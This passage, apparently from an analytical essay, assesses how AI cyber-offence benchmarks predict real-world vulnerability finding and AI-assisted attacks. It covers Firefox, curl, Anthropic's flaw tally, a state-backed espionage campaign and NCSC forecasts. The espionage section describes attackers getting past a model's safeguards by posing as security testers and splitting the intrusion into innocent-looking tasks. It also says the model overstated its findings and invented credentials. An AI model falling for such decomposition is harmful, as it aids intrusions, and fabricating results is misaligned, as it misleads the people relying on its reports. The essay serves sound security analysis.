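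*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, reports that the model found over ten times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6 had. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. The range scores ranked the two models correctly but did not indicate how many more vulnerabilities Mythos Preview would find.

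Much of the jump may come from how Mozilla used the model rather than from the model itself. Between the two rounds, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its existing testing tools, ran it on many machines at once and refined it with the engineers who received the reports. Mozilla says both the models and its techniques for using them improved a lot. With the new scaffold, even Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

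The two totals are also in different units. The 22 are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs), while the 271 are individual bugs, which Mozilla grouped with others under three CVEs. Comparing the models by CVEs would make Mythos Preview look weaker.

Running both models in the same scaffold on the same old version of Firefox would show how much of the gain came from the model. Results on the current version can't show this, because the flaws found in each round are fixed and the next model has a harder search.

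### One confirmed flaw in curl

Mythos Preview did far worse on curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. A scan in May covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team confirmed only one, a flaw of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. Stenberg concludes that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

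The result is fair evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview would find serious flaws anywhere, but weaker evidence that it was no better than other tools. In the preceding eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg points out that the first tools had the easiest bugs to find. The result also comes from a single report by one person with access to the model, whereas Mozilla had a large team and months of practice, and curl is a much smaller program than Firefox.

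The scan probably did not find every flaw, either. Stenberg expected more to turn up, and security researchers reported new suspected flaws while he was drafting his post. Any that proved real would probably be ones Mythos Preview had missed.

By the spring of 2026, neither project had seen an AI find a new kind of flaw. Stenberg says the tools find new examples of familiar mistakes, and The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. So a benchmark of known flaws is probably a better guide for searching source code than it was for Zero Energy, where the models had to do original research. But the benchmark can't measure how many such flaws a given program still contains.

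### No guarantee that there is anything to find

Nearly every benchmark task has a solution, and the few exceptions are mistakes. A real program may have no reachable flaw, so both success and failure mean something different on real software than on a benchmark.

Suppose half of all programs of some type contain a serious flaw, and an agent finds it 60% of the time when it exists. If the agent searches one such program and reports nothing, the program still has a 29% chance of containing the flaw. The owner would need the agent's detection rate to work this out, and a benchmark can supply that rate only if its flaws are about as well hidden as the real ones. The agent also cannot tell whether further searching would be worth the money.

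The effect on reported successes is larger. Let *f* be the share of places in the code that contain a real flaw, *d* the chance that the agent detects a real one, and *e* the chance that it wrongly reports a flaw where there is none. The share of its reports that are correct is:

*d* × *f* / (*d* × *f* + *e* × (1 − *f*))

With *d* at 80% and *e* at 2%, an agent searching neglected code where 1 place in 100 has a flaw will be right in about 29% of its reports. In well-tested code where only 1 place in 1,000 has a flaw, the same agent will be right in about 4%. A program that has been through years of testing and several AI scans will therefore produce a smaller share of correct reports than a neglected one, which may partly explain what happened with curl.

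In a benchmark where every program has a flaw, *f* is 1 and the formula gives 100% whatever the value of *e*, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. To measure them, an evaluator would have to include programs that experts believe to be sound and count the flaws the agent reports in them.

Feedback from the target keeps *e* low, since an agent that can check its own work discards most of its mistakes. In Mozilla's early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read code without running it and raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer scaffold makes the agent write a test that triggers the bug. A crash is enough to confirm most memory errors, which are common in browsers. The curl scan found no memory errors. Its false positives described intended behaviour, and a crash can't show whether behaviour is intended. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake when it took an ordinary server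 reply for a successful login.

Live networks are also noisy. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that the leading models still struggled in open-ended or noisy environments and relied on people to set goals and correct errors. Yet the top score on Cybench had by then risen from 10% to 82% in under two years. Zero Energy suggests that the best models have since become much better at directing their own work, but it had no real users whose ordinary activity might mislead an agent.

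### The cost of checking

Checking each report has become the main constraint for defenders. Stenberg's team spent several hours on the five findings in the Mythos report, which also left them about twenty ordinary bugs to investigate. Stenberg had already closed curl's bug bounty programme in January, before that scan, to try to reduce the flood of bad reports. The programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

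Anthropic (2026) publishes a running tally of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the numbers at each stage were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

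The firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, but this rate measures something different from the one in five that survived on curl. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. A maintainer would count many of those as wasted effort. The firms have also reviewed only about one candidate in six, starting with those that appeared severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

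Mythos Preview is less reliable at rating the severity of flaws than at finding real ones. As of May, the reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An early headline like "thousands of severe flaws" could therefore be nearly right about the number of flaws but wrong by almost half about how many were severe.

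Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the rate of true positives, because Anthropic's public ledger then had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry to edit and refile it. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has since published many individual findings, but outsiders still can't check most of the total.

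Maintainers may be too stretched to patch real flaws quickly, so the small number of patches doesn't show that the flaws are imaginary. Anthropic says several maintainers told it they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. A report takes less work to check when it comes with proof. Mozilla said the short test cases in Anthropic's first reports let its team reproduce each issue quickly, according to SC Media (2026).

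Checking a model's reports can easily cost more than producing them. If a model spends $30 on each report and an expert takes two hours at $60 an hour to check it, each confirmed flaw costs about $160 when 94% of the reports are right and $750 when 20% are. Evaluators who quote only the cost of tokens leave out most of that expense. An attacker may pay less, because they need only one flaw that works and can discard the remaining reports unread once an exploit succeeds. The same model may therefore save an attacker more effort than it saves a volunteer who maintains software.

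### Whether real systems are easier

Many real systems are easier to attack than a hardened range, even though all these differences make real targets look harder than tests. Each of the ten professionals who tested the university network found at least one critical flaw, the kind that gives control of a machine, in about ten hours. The university required strict patching, monthly scans for known flaws and a firewall on each machine, with heavier defences only where the risk was higher. But with 8,000 machines, some will usually have been missed.

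ARTEMIS, using models from 2025, found serious flaws in the university's network, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Zero Energy required a whole attack and the university trial required only separate findings. Still, the results suggest that failure on a hardened range is weak evidence that a model can't harm an ordinary organisation.

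Attackers can also choose their targets. If only 1 company in 20 is weak enough for an agent to break into, a criminal who tries 50 companies at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Legitimate flaw-hunters can choose their targets too. Irregular notes that an agent from XBOW reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, although agents at the time were still unreliable in realistic environments. A high rank there shows that an agent can find many flaws across a wide choice of targets, which is easier than finding one in a particular target.

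A spy who wants the files of one well-run company can't switch to an easier target, so the hardened range represents that case better. Some real targets, such as Firefox, are also very well defended. Evaluators could cover both cases by testing a model on a sample of ordinary networks, with their owners' permission, and reporting the share in which it found a way in. The university study did this for one network.

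## Attacks by criminals and states using AI

Attackers don't publish their success rates. Information about their use of AI comes mainly from developers who catch people misusing their models and from agencies that help the victims, and each group sees only part of what happens.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that spies were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" in that attribution. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into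 "a handful" of them.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, when to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving its findings. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. In both, human review took between 1% and 14% of the total time.

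The model often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the spies had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes on the university network.

Outsiders can't check much of this account, because Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces for other investigators to look for. The 80–90% figure is based on the number, pattern and pace of requests, which reached several per second at the peak. That pace shows that software was sending the requests, but it is weaker evidence about who made the decisions, since an ordinary script can be just as fast and the group had written its own software to direct the model. Even if the model did 80–90% of the work, it may have contributed less than that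 to the result, because ten minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than four hours spent searching it.

Anthropic's safeguards failed at first because the group posed as security firms doing defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because it went on for so long, and banned the accounts. The developer of a closed model may therefore notice a long attack and end it, a risk that tests with safeguards off do not include.

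### What the tests implied at the time

In September 2025, a test of AI agents working without human help would have given little reason to expect break-ins at large organisations. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, until April 2026. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that leading models still relied on people to set goals and correct errors.

The spies supplied that help, and their software kept track of the attack between sessions, which made up for the poor memory that AISI blames for the early plateau of older models. A little human help can raise the success rate a great deal. Suppose an attack has four stages and an agent working alone gets through each one half the time. It will finish about 6% of its attempts. If a person rescues half of the failures at each stage, it will finish about 32%. Evaluators could measure this difference by letting a person step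 in for a few minutes during some of the runs.

The campaign's success rate is hard to compare with a test score. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. But it chose those targets for their intelligence value, so they do not represent organisations in general. The group might also have got into more if Anthropic had not cut it off.

### The British record in 2026

According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026. It helped with 337 incidents and rated 80 of those as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and known flaws in systems connected to the internet.

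During the same year, the best models went from never finishing The Last Ones to finishing it in 7 of 10 attempts. The number of attacks did not follow in any obvious way:

| Date in 2026 | Tests and warnings | Attacks observed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to finish The Last Ones | – |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance expects AI to transform hacking within months | – |
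| July | Kimi K3, soon to be open-weight, finishes The Last Ones once | – |
| 22 September | Software makers have issued patches at record rates since June | No comparable rise |
| 3 November | The NCSC warns of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months | No rise to match the flaws found |
| 24 November | – | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" since September |

The September observation comes from Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, and the early November one comes from The Record's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

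The two November statements may describe different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. The earlier one was that experts had not seen attackers exploit software flaws at a rate matching the surge in newly discovered flaws. The later one concerns attacks that involve AI. Those could increase without a rise in total attacks if criminals switched to AI tools but attacked no more often. The NCSC also may not have been sure of the pattern until late November, because agencies take time to recognise one.

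*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), the NCSC's account of the rise in AI-driven attacks, reports that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made scaffolds written for authorised security testing. The NCSC says that attackers combine these with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers reportedly used one framework in an October intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

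The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC says the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. AISI's cyber ranges did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so they are a poor guide to how many of these attacks a security team would stop.

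The NCSC gives no figures for the rise. The rise could mean twice as many incidents or twenty times as many, so nobody can use the NCSC's statement to check a numerical forecast.

### The forecast to 2028

In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), a longer forecast published with its annual review, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. The annual review also calls it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%.

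The forecast of the ransomware attack has a date and a probability, unlike AISI's hope that Zero Energy would last "a lot longer". It will still be hard to score, because "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries a model while it runs or one that somebody wrote with a model's help. An attack of the second kind might already have happened without anyone knowing.

*National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects attackers mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, rather than hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. Four weeks later, AISI announced that the Astra models had taken over a hardened network by themselves, which the NCSC called a "major step change". This result is compatible with the NCSC's forecast, which is about what most attackers will choose to do, not what the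 best models can do.

Earlier forecasts have held up fairly well, partly because they were cautious. In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing methods. It expected more sophisticated uses to remain limited to actors with good training data and other resources. The 2025 espionage campaign fits this forecast, since a well-resourced state group carried it out largely with openly available tools. In its next forecast, which runs to 2027, the NCSC was again almost certain that attacks would become more frequent and intense. It did not specify how large either increase would be, so even a small one would make the forecast correct.

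At least one forecast may have put AI-assisted attacks too far in the future. In June 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Five months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses across several sectors. Whether these attacks already count as "at scale" is a matter of judgement.

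### Why the best model's score is a poor guide

The number of successful attacks depends on both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. If spies use an excellent model against 30 organisations and succeed with 20% of them, they break into six. If criminals use a mediocre model against 20,000 organisations and succeed with 0.5%, they break into 100. A test of the best model estimates something like the 20% success rate, but the spies' attacks account for only six of the 106 break-ins.

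Most attackers can't easily use the best model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, and OpenAI vets people who want the more permissive version of Astra. Illegal resellers weaken these controls, but their customers may still face the developer's filters and monitors.

Open-weight models have no such controls, but AISI found that the leading ones trail closed models in performance by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An attacker who downloaded an open model in the summer of 2026 could therefore use one roughly as capable as a closed model from the previous winter. AISI warns that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

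The cheapest useful model may matter more for the volume of attacks than the strongest. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would pay for about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made much less progress on The Last Ones, so those runs would be poor value against a single difficult target, but they could be very good value against thousands of neglected networks, where the first few steps may be enough.

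Attackers' skill also affects the timing. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse refers to the danger from AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise expects the most advanced AI operations to stay with capable states that can adapt or build their own models. Ready-made frameworks reduce the skill that simpler attacks require. When someone releases a good framework, attacks can increase even though no model has improved, and a chart of test scores by model would not show the change.

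Attackers also need a reason to change their methods. A criminal who makes a good living from stolen passwords gains little from a model that can do original security research. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors, though highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Politics may matter most for attacks on infrastructure, since the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes 75% of those in Britain to hostile states. The NCSC names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it highly likely that China intends to. A state with the ability and the intention may still wait years for a crisis in which an attack would be useful.

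Defenders respond to the same advances by fixing flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that is fixed in time, however capable their model is. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The British government planned a four-week pilot of leading AI systems on its own networks, then expanded it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems.

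NCSC officials have described the balance between attackers and defenders differently. Chismon argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely because they know at once whether an exploit has worked, while defenders often have no clear sign of success and can shut down the system they are trying to protect by mistake. His argument fits AISI's finding that larger token budgets help most where an agent can check its own work. Together, they suggest that attackers will gain more than defenders from very long runs. In its annual review, however, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them. Chismon was writing about the near term, so both views could be right, but they imply very different numbers of attacks over the next year or two.

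### What Kimi K3 could do for anyone

An evaluation of an open-weight model avoids some of these difficulties. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI planned to release the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own machines.

UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

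Kimi K3's average is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. That gap is within AISI's range of four to seven months, so a forecast based on that range would have been roughly right about Kimi K3's progress through the network. It is harder to tell whether the forecast would have been right about exploits, because the assessment compares Kimi K3's exploit results with those of the best American models, not with those of models from the previous winter.

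Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks, so the test conditions were close to those of a criminal who downloads it. The one attack it completed sets a lower bound on what attackers can do with it, at least against a small, weakly defended network that they have already entered. This lower bound will last because Moonshot can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

The assessment was quick. The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also could not say how many people would use Kimi K3 for attacks. The marked rise that the NCSC reported began a month or two after the planned release of the weights, but the NCSC does not say which open models attackers were using. Those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses that an older model might have exploited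 just as well.

### Whether the tests gave useful warning

The slow arrival of AI-assisted attacks can also count in the tests' favour. AISI says that the April results prompted international warnings, and the Five Eyes alliance wrote in June, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC later said that attacks began to rise about three months after that. A government that waited for evidence from real incidents would have started preparing in November.

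The warning may have reduced the number of attacks, if it led companies to patch their software faster and so left attackers fewer openings. That would explain the low figures for the summer, but so would a false alarm. Comparing organisations that patched quickly with similar ones that did not would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The tests deserve only limited credit. The NCSC believes that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and organisations did not need an AI evaluation to know that they should install updates. The tests mainly made old advice more urgent. They also did not reliably indicate when attacks would come. The rise began about five months after a model first finished The Last Ones, but the Chinese espionage campaign took place seven months before any model had done so. With only one case before that milestone and one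 after it, forecasters have no typical delay to apply to the Astra models' success on Zero Energy.

AISI treats the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. That is long enough to install updates and disconnect forgotten machines, but too short for a hospital or power company that needs years to replace an old control system.

### Attacks that nobody sees or reports

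All these comparisons depend on incomplete records. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer. Agencies hear more often about attacks that are easy to detect. A victim may discover a break-in without learning whether a person or a model carried it out.

The number of AI-assisted attacks that an agency knows about can be written as:

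*K* = *N* × *d* × *r* × *a*

Here *N* is the true number, *d* is the share that victims detect, *r* is the share of detected attacks that they report, and *a* is the share of reported attacks in which investigators recognise the use of AI. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks in a month. Victims detect half of them and report a fifth of those, and investigators recognise AI in one report out of ten. The agency will know of 10. If investigators then learn what the common frameworks look like and recognise AI in three reports out of ten, the agency will know of 30, although the number of attacks hasn't changed.

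Some of the rise since September may have this cause, because investigators will have learned from the FBI's warning what to look for. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the frameworks are cheap and widely available and organisations in several sectors reported incidents. The same formula also weakens the September observation that attacks had not increased. Attackers may by then have been using AI for months without anyone recognising it, so the delays measured from public reports are probably longer than the real ones.

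The NCSC's figures suggest that reporting is far from complete. In the year to August, its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise, more than four times the number of attack reports the NCSC received. Some of those alerts will have been false or minor, so the gap is only a rough indication of how many attacks go unreported.

A planned British law would make regulated organisations report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours, and would bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules for the first time. Better reporting would make future forecasts easier to check. But the number of known attacks would also jump when the law takes effect, perhaps just as open-weight models reach the level of the Astra models. To distinguish increased reporting from a real rise in attacks, the NCSC could compare the reports with its Early Warning alerts,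 which don't depend on victims reporting attacks.
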